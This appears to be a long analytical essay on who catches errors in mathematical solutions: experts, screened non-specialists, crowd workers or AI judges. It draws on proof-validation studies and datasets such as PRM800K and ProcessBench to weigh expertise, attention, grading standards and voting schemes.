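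One likely reason for the small gap is that departments usually choose undergraduate assistants from students who did well in the course. These assistants also had experience with its material already. A graduate student may know far more computer science without knowing more about this assignment. The undergraduates are therefore more like non-specialists who have passed a demanding test than like the first-year students at Loughborough.

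The assistants also used a shared rubric, a list of descriptions from which a grader picks one. The course's rubric for a similar problem has six levels, from "fully correct" to "absent or fundamentally flawed". Under this rubric, graders need not verify every calculation if the logic is sound and the final answer is correct. Without that instruction, people with different training might disagree about whether to do so. Two graders can also choose the same level for different reasons, so agreement on a grade does not show that they found the same errors.

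A rubric alone does not guarantee agreement, however. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the same rubric and the instructor's solution to OpenAI's o3-mini. Its solution grades matched the graduates' 67% of the time and the undergraduates' 63% of the time. On part E, the two groups of assistants gave matching grades 93% of the time, but each group's grades matched the model's only 33% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but graded them more harshly than the assistants did, and it penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. The assistants probably agreed with each other partly because they knew what the course expected.

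The assistants may also have overlooked some of the same errors. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a paper on labeling in education research, describes evidence that high agreement sometimes hides superficial judgements. An expert could have tested for this by checking the 130 matching grades.

In *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, 34 students with different levels of preparation worked on proofs about algorithms. Their preparation was a poor predictor of how well they did. Performance on particular kinds of proof, including proofs by induction, explained the differences better. This suggests that testing candidates for a labeling project on the relevant kind of problem may be more useful than counting the courses they have taken.

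### Crowd workers and experts on factual errors

Researchers have also compared how well experts and crowd workers (people hired online for short tasks) find factual errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions correctly and then write versions with deliberate errors. One flawed answer to a question about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day. Judges saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie.

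The 377 crowd workers had each completed over 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The difference between two ratings gives an expected score in a direct comparison, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows the correct version's expected scores, calculated from the published ratings for the longer answers.

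| Errors in the other answer | Crowd workers: score for the correct answer | Experts: score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |

A score of 50% would mean no preference. The crowd workers favoured the correct answer only slightly, even over an answer with several major errors. Experts noticed major errors much more often but did little better on a single minor one. The experts' figures are less certain because they judged only 200 pairs, while the crowd workers judged 5,280. Judges chose the answer they thought was better overall, so someone could notice an error and still prefer the answer that contained it.

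Specialist knowledge probably does not explain much of this gap. Wu and Aji had removed questions that required it, and the experts' qualification was in effect their education and command of English. The experts may have read more carefully. They spent about two minutes on each pair, while the crowd workers could submit an answer after only 20 seconds. Effort could also explain some of the difference between novices and experts in mathematics.

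*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) had crowd workers and experts judge whether a short text is consistent with a source. Three crowd workers labeled each of 400 examples. They agreed 60.5% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.07. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.85 afterwards. The 0.49 is the fairer comparison because the crowd workers had no such discussion.

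The experts also had the harder examples, since they labeled only those on which language models disagreed with the original label. On such examples, the crowd workers' kappa was about zero. But the experts were two of the paper's authors, who knew the guidelines well, whereas the crowd workers had no special training. Nahum and colleagues deliberately studied workers with minimal qualifications and note that trained ones may be more reliable. The comparison leaves out workers like Uesato's labelers, who had passed a test and a later check.

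Recruiting crowd workers who call themselves experts may not improve accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Students recruited locally were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the recruitment website's description of expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Crowd workers may also have paid less attention than the students, in which case better screening for knowledge would not close the whole gap.

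## Which errors take expertise to catch

Overall hit rates do not show which errors experts catch and novices miss. Anyone who knows school arithmetic can find a wrong sum, but someone who has never learned that a theorem has conditions is unlikely to notice when a solution ignores them. Many errors fall in between, because a non-specialist could confirm them with a small example but would first have to suspect the step. Most of the evidence comes from students and mathematicians reading short proofs, because the labeling projects described so far do not compare experts and non-experts on particular types of error.

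### Three tasks at every step

*Using warranted implications to understand and validate proofs* (Weber and Alcock, 2005) analyses what readers must do to check a step. In Inglis and Alcock's summary, they must notice that the step needs a warrant, infer the warrant, and judge whether it holds.

Suppose a solution has to show that the sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on eventually exceed any given number. The reason given is that each sum is larger than the last. The unstated assumption is that every increasing sequence eventually exceeds any given number, which is false, since 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps increasing but never reaches 1. But the sums in the problem do increase and do eventually exceed any given number, so a reader who checks only whether each statement is true will find no mistake.

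A reader can accept a step for any sound reason, including one the author never thought of. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), eight mathematicians thought aloud as they read short proofs. Of the 225 statements they evaluated, they accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. In the other 77 cases they hesitated, then found a reason to accept the statement. The reason was a short proof in 15 of these cases, an informal argument in 33 and examples in 19, while the last 10 reasons fitted no category. Inglis and Alcock point out that rejecting a step is harder, because the reader presumably has to work out which warrant the author intended before calling it false.

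Weber and Alcock did not say which of the three tasks students fail at. In a separate study, *Proof validation in real analysis* (2005), they asked 13 mathematics undergraduates to judge a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six (46%) rejected it, but only two (15%) did so for valid mathematical reasons, according to Weber, who concludes that most students do not infer and check warrants. A project that collects labels without explanations would count all six as correct. Because the study used only one proof, it is weak evidence on whether the other students lacked the habit of checking warrants or didn't know enough analysis to judge this proof.

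### Two minimum problems

The same omission can lead to a wrong answer in one problem and a right answer in a similar one. In both problems, the solver has to find the minimum of a product for positive x and y. The solver bounds each factor separately, using the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product.

| Step | (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x) | (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) |
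|---|---|---|
| Bound the first factor | x + 1/y ≥ 2√(x/y) | x + 1/y ≥ 2√(x/y) |
| Bound the second factor | y + 4/x ≥ 4√(y/x) | y + 1/x ≥ 2√(y/x) |
| Multiply the bounds | product ≥ 8 | product ≥ 4 |
| State the answer | the minimum is 8 (false) | the minimum is 4 (true, but unproved) |

Every inequality in the table is true, but the last step assumes that the lower bound is the minimum, which holds only if the product actually reaches the bound. The solver never checked whether it does. In the left-hand problem, the two sides of the first inequality are equal only when xy = 1, and those of the second only when xy = 4, so the product never reaches 8. Multiplying out gives xy + 4/(xy) + 5, which has a minimum of 9 when xy = 2. In the right-hand problem, both equalities hold when xy = 1, so the product does reach 4.

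A screened non-specialist would need to know that a minimum is a value the expression actually takes. Trying numbers would then make them suspect the left-hand solution, since x = y = 1 gives 10, x = 1 with y = 2 gives 9, and nothing gives 8. To be certain, they would have to multiply out the expression or check when each inequality becomes an equality, both of which take only school algebra. A graduate-trained annotator certainly knows the difference between a bound and a minimum but may not have used this inequality for years. A former Olympiad contestant has probably practised many such problems and would check for equality first. These expectations are based on each group's usual training, not on measurements.

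An answer key helps only with the left-hand problem. The key gives 9, so the labeler knows that the solution contains an error but might still blame one of the true inequalities. For the right-hand problem, the key gives 4, which matches the solver's answer. A full reference solution is more useful because it would normally state that equality holds at xy = 1, and a careful reader could notice that the solver never states this.

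On problems from the Olympiad shortlist, Mahdavi and colleagues found that a correct answer rarely came with a fully correct solution. On the problems that had a final answer, DeepSeek's model answered 63.2% correctly, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 48.3% correctly, and only 14.3% of those solutions were fully correct. An answer key would not have helped labelers spot the flawed solutions, because their final answers were right.

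The correct label for the last step of the right-hand solution depends on the project. Jia and colleagues would mark it as an error because it does not follow from the earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues asked labelers to mark only major mistakes, so a labeler could reasonably pass it. Two people who both see the gap may therefore label the step differently, whatever their training.

### What each type of error requires

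The three tasks also help sort common errors by what the labeler needs to catch them. For each error, the table's middle column gives the task that seems most likely to go wrong.

| Type of error | Likely point of failure | What the labeler has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or copying slip | Judging the step | School arithmetic and algebra |
| Misread condition | Noticing the mismatch | What the problem's words mean |
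| Proving the converse | Noticing what the argument assumes | Which statement is given and which needs proof |
| Missing case | Noticing the omission | What the possibilities are |
| Theorem used outside its conditions | Noticing that there are conditions | The exact conditions |
| True but unproved claim | Judging whether a reason is needed | What a solver may take for granted |

One of the student arguments in Inglis and Alcock's experiment contains a mistake that takes only school algebra to find. It rewrites 9n² + 6n + 1 as 3n(n + 2) + 1, although 3n(n + 2) is 3n² + 6n. The next line concludes that the number is divisible by 3, even though the rewritten expression is a multiple of 3 plus 1. Half of the first-year students accepted the argument. They could surely have multiplied out the bracket, so they probably didn't check the line or didn't think the slip mattered.

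Experts make slips too. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate calculation mistakes with a solver who squares 2 instead of cubing it and concludes that xyz is at most 4. Their explanation of the mistake correctly calculates 2³ = 8, but then mistakenly gives the bound as 27 instead of 8.

**Misread conditions.** Uesato's screened labelers agreed poorly on solutions with correct answers, and some of the disputed errors were misreadings that a labeler could miss by checking only the arithmetic. Advanced training doesn't prevent such lapses. One of Weber's mathematicians tested a claim about numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and chose 8, which leaves no remainder. The mistake did no harm because the claim also holds for 8. None of these studies measured whether experts catch more misreadings than non-specialists do.

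The evidence for a gap between experts and non-experts is strongest for arguments that prove the converse of the intended statement. One of the Seldens' arguments is supposed to prove that n is a multiple of 3 but assumes it in the second line. Every mathematician at Loughborough and in Weber's study rejected the argument, but most of the first-year students accepted it.

Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians worked out which assumptions an argument used and what kind of proof it was attempting before checking individual lines. One mathematician gave up on the Seldens' argument as soon as he saw that it assumed its conclusion. This check requires no number theory, and it doesn't require skimming the whole proof, because the main assumptions usually come first.

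It may be possible to teach labelers to check a proof's logical structure. In *Research on the teaching and learning of proof*, Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber discuss the Seldens' view that setting up this structure is largely a procedure, which teachers could explain directly. Stylianides and colleagues doubt that it is entirely a procedure, since a student still has to choose between, say, a direct proof and a proof by cases. A labeler has less to decide because the solver has already made that choice.

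Some missing cases are easy to look for. When a mathematician in Weber's study saw an argument begin with odd numbers, he looked ahead to check that it also covered even ones. Other cases are harder to think of. In a solution that Mahdavi and colleagues print, a model has to find every function f on the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). It finds all the solutions whose graph is a straight line, then says only that no others appear to exist.

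The model's conclusion correctly lists f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c, where c is any whole number, but its final answer leaves out f(n) = 0. The model also gives no good reason for excluding other functions, which a short argument would rule out. Setting a = 0 gives f(0) + 2f(b) = f(f(b)). Setting a = 1 and replacing b with b − 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b − 1) = f(f(b)). The right-hand sides match, so f(b) − f(b − 1) is the same for every b, and the graph must be a straight line. A former contestant would probably expect a substitution like this and notice that it is missing. Someone who has never seen such an equation may not realise that other kinds of function are possible. These studies did not measure who catches the omission.

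False general claims are sometimes easy to refute. The sixth argument in Inglis and Alcock's experiment includes the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. A counterexample is 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians in this study and in Weber's rejected the argument, although none of Weber's eight specialised in number theory. Nearly half of the students accepted it, even though all of them could have followed the counterexample.

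An error can be much harder to spot when the solver uses a real theorem but ignores one of its conditions. For example, the infinite sum sin x + (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 + … has a definite value for every x, but differentiating each term separately gives cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x + …, which never settles on a value. A labeler who has only differentiated finite sums, where this method always works, has no reason to think that a condition exists, so extra care won't make up for the missing knowledge. None of the studies here compared experts and non-specialists on a misapplied theorem of this kind.

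Expertise also varies by field. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians could not decide whether one statement in a valid, published number-theory proof was justified. Another said that in analysis, his own field, he has many examples and counterexamples in mind and can trust his intuition, but in number theory he has to check every step logically.

**True but unproved claims.** Another of the Seldens' arguments goes straight from n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n. The claim follows because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The step can fail for numbers that aren't prime. For example, 4 divides 2 × 2 but does not divide 2. All eight of Weber's mathematicians supplied the missing reason. Five still rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said it depended on whether the student had already learned the theorem.

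At Loughborough, the students rejected this argument at least as often as the mathematicians did, so there is no sign that only experts notice such gaps. A mathematician may fill in the missing reason so easily that the omission seems harmless. If a project counts every unproved claim as an error, annotators with more expertise could even catch fewer errors unless the instructions make this rule clear.

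### Six failures in Olympiad solutions

The proofs in these studies are mostly short and written by people. Mahdavi and colleagues sorted the errors that language models make on much harder problems into six types. The table gives an example of each type from their paper, with a question or test that could expose the error.

| Failure type | What the model did | A way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
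| Proof by example | Tried one, two and three walls in a labyrinth, then stated a formula for any number | Ask what covers four walls or more |
| Proposal without verification | Claimed that anyone with several friends always has two who are not friends with each other | Consider three mutual friends |
| Inventing wrong facts | Claimed that the total weights of two different sets of blocks differ by at least 1, if not equal | Compare a block of weight 1 with one of weight 1.5 |
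| Begging the question | Showed that one expression meets the conditions, then claimed that everything meeting them depends on it | Ask which direction the argument proves |
| Solution by trial and error | Found the straight-line solutions to an equation and dismissed all others | Ask why no others can exist |
| Calculation mistakes | Described an alternating pattern and gave it the wrong last value for odd lengths | Write out the pattern for length three |

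None of these tests requires university mathematics, even though most of the problems come from the Olympiad shortlist. The circular argument is the easiest to miss, because its algebra is all correct and a labeler who checks only the equations would pass it. It shows that x² + y² + z² − xyz stays the same under three substitutions, and so does any polynomial built from it. But the problem requires the converse, that every polynomial with this property is built from that expression.

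The blocks solution has a second error that the published explanation does not mention. The solution first states that consecutive totals are at least 1 apart, then concludes that they are at most 1 apart. A labeler could catch this by comparing the two statements, without knowing whether the first is true.

These examples probably make the work look easier than it is. Mahdavi and colleagues chose them to illustrate each type clearly, and a test that looks obvious once someone has found the faulty step may be hard to think of beforehand.

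Some of the six types of error seem to take little expertise to catch. In *Mathematics majors' perceptions of conviction, validity, and proof* (2010), Weber asked successful undergraduates to evaluate arguments. Inglis and Alcock report that few of them thought checking examples could be a valid proof, but many accepted invalid deductive arguments. Students like these should recognise an overt proof by example but might accept a false deduction that looks like a proof.

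A small test at the University of Colorado produced a similar pattern. *Validation of Mathematical Proofs* (2009), by the Assessment & Evaluation Center for Inquiry-Based Learning in Mathematics, reports on 24 number-theory students, 14 of them from an inquiry-based course. Both groups recognised that a calculus argument based on appearances was not a proof. Students from ordinary courses more often mistook a deductive argument with an invalid structure for a fully rigorous proof. But the differences between the groups were not consistent across similar problems, and the volunteers were good students.

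The Colorado students also rated how well they understood each argument on a scale from 1 to 5. Invalid arguments averaged 4.3 in the inquiry-based course and 4.4 in ordinary courses, about the same as valid ones. Feeling that you understand a solution therefore does little to keep you from missing an error. The students did find invalid arguments less convincing, rating them 3.0 and 3.4 respectively, compared with 4.3 and 4.0 for valid ones. Asking labelers how convinced they are might reveal some doubts that they can't express in a verdict of valid or invalid.

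Presentation can mislead people too. Weber describes an earlier study in which trainee primary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. Language models often present solutions under neat headings, which could make a weak argument look more rigorous to a reader who judges by form.

The need for expertise may depend on the kind of problem. Mahdavi and colleagues found that proof by example and trial and error were more common in solutions to problems with a final answer, while invented facts and unverified proposals were more common in solutions to problems without one. If Weber's undergraduates are a guide, non-specialists are more likely to miss the last two types, and they can't check a proof against an answer key. Invented facts were also the most frequent failure for four of the five models and the second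 most frequent for the fifth.

Catching an invented theorem does not always take an expert. One of the paper's made-up examples uses a "Harmonic Square Root Theorem", under which the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is roughly 2√n plus a constant of about 0.58. For n = 100 this gives about 20.6, but the sum is only about 5.2. A labeler with a spreadsheet could find the discrepancy in a minute, while an expert might recognise at once that the theorem doesn't exist.

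### Knowledge or care

One could test whether an error takes expertise to catch by showing non-specialists the faulty step and asking whether it follows. If they can explain the problem, they had enough knowledge but needed to look harder or in the right place. If they still see nothing wrong, they probably lack the knowledge.

The Seldens' interviews come close to this test. Most of their students rejected the argument that assumes its conclusion only after the interviewer asked questions, so they evidently knew enough to recognise the error. But the questions drew their attention to the argument's wording, and a labeler working alone gets no such help. Deciding which step to doubt may be the hardest part of labeling a long solution.

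Expertise also saves time. Weber's mathematicians accepted 54% of the statements at once. Suppose a labeler needs five minutes to test a step properly. A non-specialist who tests all 13 steps of a solution needs 65 minutes, while an expert who can safely accept seven of them without testing needs about 30. If a project pays both for half an hour, the non-specialist will leave seven steps untested and may miss errors they could have caught. The experts' higher hit rate would then partly reflect their speed.

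The experts' shortcuts can also miss errors. In two cases, Weber's mathematicians accepted a general statement after checking a single example. One had to judge whether 3 raised to any even power, plus 1, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8. He worked out that 3² + 1 is 10, which leaves remainder 2, and accepted the statement. It is true, but the same check would not have caught a false statement that held in the first case.

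## Where more expertise stops improving labels

Hiring people with more training improves labels only if mistakes come from not knowing enough mathematics. It should stop helping when a problem is so easy that anyone who has passed a screening test can follow every step, when a labeler knows enough to catch an error but overlooks it, or when two labelers notice the same gap in an argument but disagree about whether it counts as an error. The available figures can't show whether experts label grade-school problems better than screened non-specialists. There is clearer evidence that experts overlook errors and apply different standards.

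### Agreement on grade-school problems

If grade-school problems are easy enough for anyone who passes screening, doctoral annotators should do no better on them than screened non-specialists. Both groups have labeled solutions to GSM8K problems with a reference solution to consult. Pairs of the non-specialists hired by Uesato and colleagues agreed on the first error 92% of the time. Zheng and colleagues had three doctoral annotators judge each solution, so agreement rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

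If each non-specialist independently gives the right label with probability q, and wrong labels never match, the first figure of 92% agreement between two people can be converted to agreement among three. Two people agree with probability q², so q is √0.92, or about 0.96, and three agree with probability q³, or about 88%. The estimate barely depends on these assumptions. When three people don't all agree, at most one of the three pairs does, so three-way agreement among the same labelers can't be lower than (3 × 0.92 − 1) / 2, which is also 88%.

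Three-way agreement among the doctoral annotators was only 66.7% on flawed GSM8K solutions. The non-specialists' figure was 21 percentage points higher, but much of the gap comes from how the two projects chose their samples and labelers.

| Labelers | Solutions counted | Three-way agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists, after the project removed four of them | Flawed and correct | 88% |
| Non-specialists, if those four had stayed | Flawed and correct | about 78% |
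| Doctoral annotators | Flawed and correct | 81% |
| Doctoral annotators | Flawed only | 67% |

The non-specialists' figure covers correct solutions as well as flawed ones, and people agree more easily on correct ones. Counting both kinds raises the doctoral annotators' agreement to 81%. That may be slightly too high for a fair comparison, because Uesato and colleagues took their solutions from problems that the model usually got wrong, so their sample probably contained more flawed solutions than correct ones.

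The table's second row includes the four labelers whom Uesato and colleagues removed. If those labelers agreed with their partners 60% of the time, as assumed before, including them lowers pairwise agreement to about 85%. Uesato and colleagues also dropped problems that labelers had flagged as ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues discarded the most disputed solutions, so the figures for doctoral annotators are too high as well.

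The two projects also defined errors differently. The non-specialists looked only for major mistakes, while the doctoral annotators also flagged missing justifications. Suppose a solution skips a reason in its second step and adds two numbers wrongly in its fourth. Nearly everyone using the narrower definition will mark the fourth step, but two annotators using the broader one can notice both problems and still disagree about whether the skipped reason matters. Asking annotators to ignore such gaps raises their agreement without making them better at finding errors.

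The solutions also differed. Some of the models that wrote solutions for the doctoral annotators were strong enough that their few wrong answers to grade-school problems probably came from misreadings, which are harder to locate than bad arithmetic. Step boundaries affect agreement too. The schoolteachers would have had nothing to disagree about if the two disputable sentences in the solution about Carl's watermelons had been in one step. Uesato and colleagues kept one step per line, while Zheng and colleagues redrew the boundaries.

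The doctoral annotators agreed more often than the non-specialists on solutions that reach the right answer. The non-specialists gave the same verdict on 87% of these, which corresponds to three-way agreement of about 80%. The doctoral annotators' collection has 200 such GSM8K solutions, seven of which contain an error. All three annotators agreed on about 185 of the 193 without errors, so they agreed on between 93% and 96% of the 200. This gap is no more reliable than the other one. Most of it would disappear if Zheng and colleagues had to discard a tenth of the right-answer solutions because annotators disagreed.

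These figures don't measure accuracy, so doctoral annotators may catch more errors in grade-school solutions, or fewer. The strongest evidence that expertise can become unnecessary comes from simpler tasks, such as sorting words, where non-specialists agreed almost perfectly. An expert could improve those labels only by catching errors that all the non-specialists missed.

### Lapses of attention

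A labeler can know everything needed to catch an error and still miss it. When two judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* disagreed, the reason was usually that one had overlooked an error. The other judge had similar training and caught it, so the first probably knew enough to catch it too. More training might still help a little, because someone who follows the routine steps easily has more attention left for the difficult ones. No known study has measured how often people with different training overlook errors they would recognise if shown them.

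A research career doesn't necessarily teach people to check every line of a proof. All eight mathematicians Weber interviewed said they read proofs for more than correctness, and three said they often care more about a proof's insights than its validity. One said they skip the proofs in research papers if they are already convinced of the result. The same mathematician would work carefully through a proof in their own field but would be inclined to believe a published proof in an unfamiliar one. Experts who label proofs outside their field may therefore check them less closely, in addition to knowing less about the subject.

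Experts also read less critically when they trust the author. Davies and colleagues showed nine mathematicians three proofs with some details left out and told them that a colleague had presented the proofs in a lecture. The mathematicians generally approved of the proofs, sometimes without reading them very critically. One assumed from the start that the text "was going to be correct and good". The omissions were small and the mathematicians could follow the arguments, so they were not wrong to accept the proofs. But a labeler who trusts a fluent model-written proof in the same way could miss a real error.

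Distrust causes the opposite problem. Four of Weber's mathematicians said they would be quicker to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would make grading endless. Labelers who expect a model to make mistakes may likewise reject a valid step because it looks odd.

Lack of time also affects experts. Weber allowed 45 minutes for four advanced arguments, and only two of the eight mathematicians finished. Scientific American describes a project that paid experts to grade AI-written proofs of problems from many fields. The graders met at Harvard for two days, whereas reviewing a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more. With so little time, experts may catch more errors than non-specialists do, but they are still likely to miss some they would otherwise have caught.

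### Disagreements about standards

Experts can understand an argument equally well and still disagree about whether it is a proof. The eight mathematicians in Weber's study all rejected the two of the Seldens' student arguments that contain clear logical errors. One mathematician dissented on the argument that the Seldens consider valid, because its first three lines were awkwardly written. The group disagreed most about the argument that gives no reason why 3 divides n. Five rejected it, two accepted it, and one would not decide.

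All eight could supply the missing reason, a standard theorem about prime numbers, but they disagreed about whether the student could use it without mentioning it. One reasoned that the exercise would be pointless if the class already knew the theorem, so the student should have proved it. Another thought the argument was valid, but not for an introductory student whose class had not yet proved the theorem.

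Across the four arguments, two of these mathematicians chosen at random would have given the same verdict 79% of the time. All the disagreement came from the awkward writing and the unstated rule about what students may assume. Instructions covering these two points could have resolved most of it, but further training in mathematics would not have helped.

A larger study found a similar disagreement. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. According to Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, the proof derives the integral of 1/x by substituting and taking limits. Eighty mathematicians called it invalid and 29 called it valid, so two chosen at random would agree only 61% of the time. If a project took the majority vote of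 three, about one panel in six would accept the proof. Adding more experts would make the outcome more predictable, but it would mostly show which standard is more common.

The mathematicians who accepted the proof may have overlooked a flaw. Hanna and Larvor point out that nobody knows how carefully they read, and that people tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. But when Inglis and colleagues showed participants, later in the experiment, an objection that other mathematicians had raised, those who had accepted the proof usually kept their verdict. Someone who had merely missed a flaw would be more likely to change theirs, as the Seldens' students did after their teacher's questions. Some participants may only have been reluctant to change their minds, but the result suggests that many didn't consider the objection serious enough to invalidate the proof.

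Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. A project that hired only pure mathematicians might therefore get more consistent labels, but those labels would reflect a stricter standard.

Greater seniority does not seem to remove such differences. Hanna and Larvor describe two studies of whether people accept conclusions drawn from a graph. Some conclusions depend on the graph being drawn accurately, such as reading from it that x − sin x always increases. Few students or professors accepted these. Others hold even if the drawing is slightly off. For example, if you already know that the function always increases, the graph shows that it crosses zero only once. Many students accepted conclusions of this kind, and the professors were divided, with a little more than half accepting them.

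In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, including 47 doctoral students and 52 faculty members, how well 20 adjectives described a short geometry proof from a well-known textbook. Scores on the four adjectives that measured precision ("careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous") varied widely, and career stage did not predict them. Participants were not judging whether the proof was correct, and a study of this size could have missed a small effect, but the results give no sign that views on rigour converge as mathematicians gain experience.

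Mathematicians agree much more on ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. They disagreed about one that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed about typical proofs. Many of those who disagreed knew that colleagues might not share their view. The disagreement about the calculus proof may therefore be unusually large for such an elementary argument.

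From more than 100 referee reports and 95 interviews with journal editors, Greiffenhagen found that referees in professional mathematics also sometimes disagree about whether an argument with gaps counts as a proof. The project described by Scientific American tried to settle this in advance by accepting any proof whose flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, but some answers were still borderline.

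### Graph theorists grading proofs by language models

Most of these studies use proofs written by people, but *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) measured how well experts agreed on proofs written by models. Three people with long experience of teaching and grading graduate mathematics judged five models' answers to 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. They had a reference solution and did not know which model had written each answer. Each grader scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect, deciding for themselves whether a partly correct proof should pass.

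The models answered every problem twice, once after a plain question and once after an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of graders.

| Graders | Plain question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The graders judged about a quarter of the proofs correct. At that rate, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to about 4 disagreements in 55 proofs, 0.77 to about 5, and 0.48 to about 11. With so few proofs, chance could explain much of the variation between pairs. The average kappa was 0.68 for the plain question and 0.61 for the step-by-step instruction, so these experts disagreed fairly often even with a reference solution.

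Nader and colleagues attribute the disagreement between experts to the subjectivity of grading graduate proofs, since experts set different thresholds for partial credit. Lapses of attention could also explain some of it. The step-by-step instruction made answers longer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's grew from an average of about 4,000 words to 7,600. The graders said they had trouble finding the main argument in this model's answers. But graders 1 and 3 agreed with each other more on the step-by-step answers, while grader 2 agreed less with both. Grader 2 may have applied a different standard to those answers or missed more in them. Asking the graders to reconsider each disputed proof after reading one another's reasons would help show which.

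### Scores of a model trained on PRM800K

The limits of non-specialist labels may also show up in models trained on them. Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the PRM800K labels. On *ProcessBench*, the model scored 68.2 on GSM8K, the easiest set, and 44.3 on Omni-MATH, the hardest. The drop could be because non-specialists label easy errors well and hard errors badly, but it has several other possible explanations.

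The PRM800K labelers judged solutions to MATH problems, which are mostly easier than those in Omni-MATH. The model's score on Omni-MATH therefore can't show how well they would have labeled Olympiad-level solutions. Even perfect labels on MATH solutions might not teach a model to recognise errors that occur mainly in harder problems.

The model may also be too weak for the harder mathematics, whatever labels it was trained on. It is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is fairly small at about seven billion parameters. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Zheng and colleagues tested without training it on these labels, also scored about 11 points lower on the harder set.

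The harder set also has far more flawed solutions that reach the right answer. PRM800K contains few solutions with right answers, so the model had little chance to learn what faulty reasoning looks like in them. The problem came from the project's choice of solutions, so expert labelers given the same solutions would not have fixed it.

The gold labels are also less certain on the harder set, so annotator disagreement could account for a small part of the model's drop.

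The score of 68.2 on GSM8K is about 26 points below what the average doctoral annotator would get, even though people who can label MATH solutions surely know enough to label grade-school ones. Something other than the labelers' knowledge must be lowering the model's score, such as limits in its own ability or differences in what the two projects count as an error. The same causes probably lower its score on Omni-MATH too. To isolate the effect of label quality, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same solutions, once with labels from non-specialists and once with labels from experts, which no known study has done.

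## What can stand in for expertise, and what it costs

A project that can't hire enough experts can combine several people's labels, show labelers a correct solution, teach them to read more carefully, or give part of the work to AI systems and proof-checking software. Which of these helps depends on why labelers miss errors. A second labeler can catch an error that the first missed through inattention, but adding labelers doesn't help when spotting the error requires knowing about a condition that nobody on the project knows.

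### Votes

Suppose three people label a solution independently, and each flags a given error with probability h. At least two of them flag it with probability 3h²(1 − h) + h³, and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − h)³. If h is instead the chance that a labeler flags a correct solution, the same formulas give the group's false-alarm rate.

| What the labelers are judging | One labeler flags it | At least two of three | At least one of three |
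|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly visible error | 70% | 78% | 97% |
| A hard error | 30% | 22% | 66% |
| A correct solution | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

A majority vote catches more errors than a single labeler only if the hit rate, h, is above 50%. Below that, the labelers who miss an error usually outvote those who see it, and adding labelers lowers the share of errors caught. With nine labelers and a hit rate of 30%, a majority catches only 10% of errors.

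An average hit rate doesn't show whether voting will help. If labelers catch half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, one labeler catches 50% overall. A majority of three catches 97% of the first half and 3% of the second, so it also catches 50% overall.

Flagging a solution when at least one labeler flags it raises the hit rate on hard errors from 30% to 66%, but nearly triples the false-alarm rate. If 10 of 100 solutions contain a hard error and the other 90 are correct, this rule flags about 7 of the 10 and about 13 of the 90. Two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so they are more useful for deciding which solutions to send to an expert than as final labels. The expert would then read about 20 solutions instead of 100.

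*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found the same trade-off in votes by AI judges. Three inexpensive open models judged 1,000 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded Olympiad-level proofs. Passes were most reliable when all three models had to pass a proof, and human graders had passed 85.5% of the proofs accepted this way. A majority vote accepted more of the good proofs, 91.2% of those that human graders had passed.

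The 85.5% suggests that the models made many of the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of proofs are sound, and each model passes 90% of the sound proofs and 20% of the flawed ones. If the models erred independently, all three would pass 73% of the sound proofs and less than 1% of the flawed ones, so over 97% of the proofs they all passed would be sound. Mistakes by the human graders could explain some of the gap between 97% and 85.5%, but probably not all of it.

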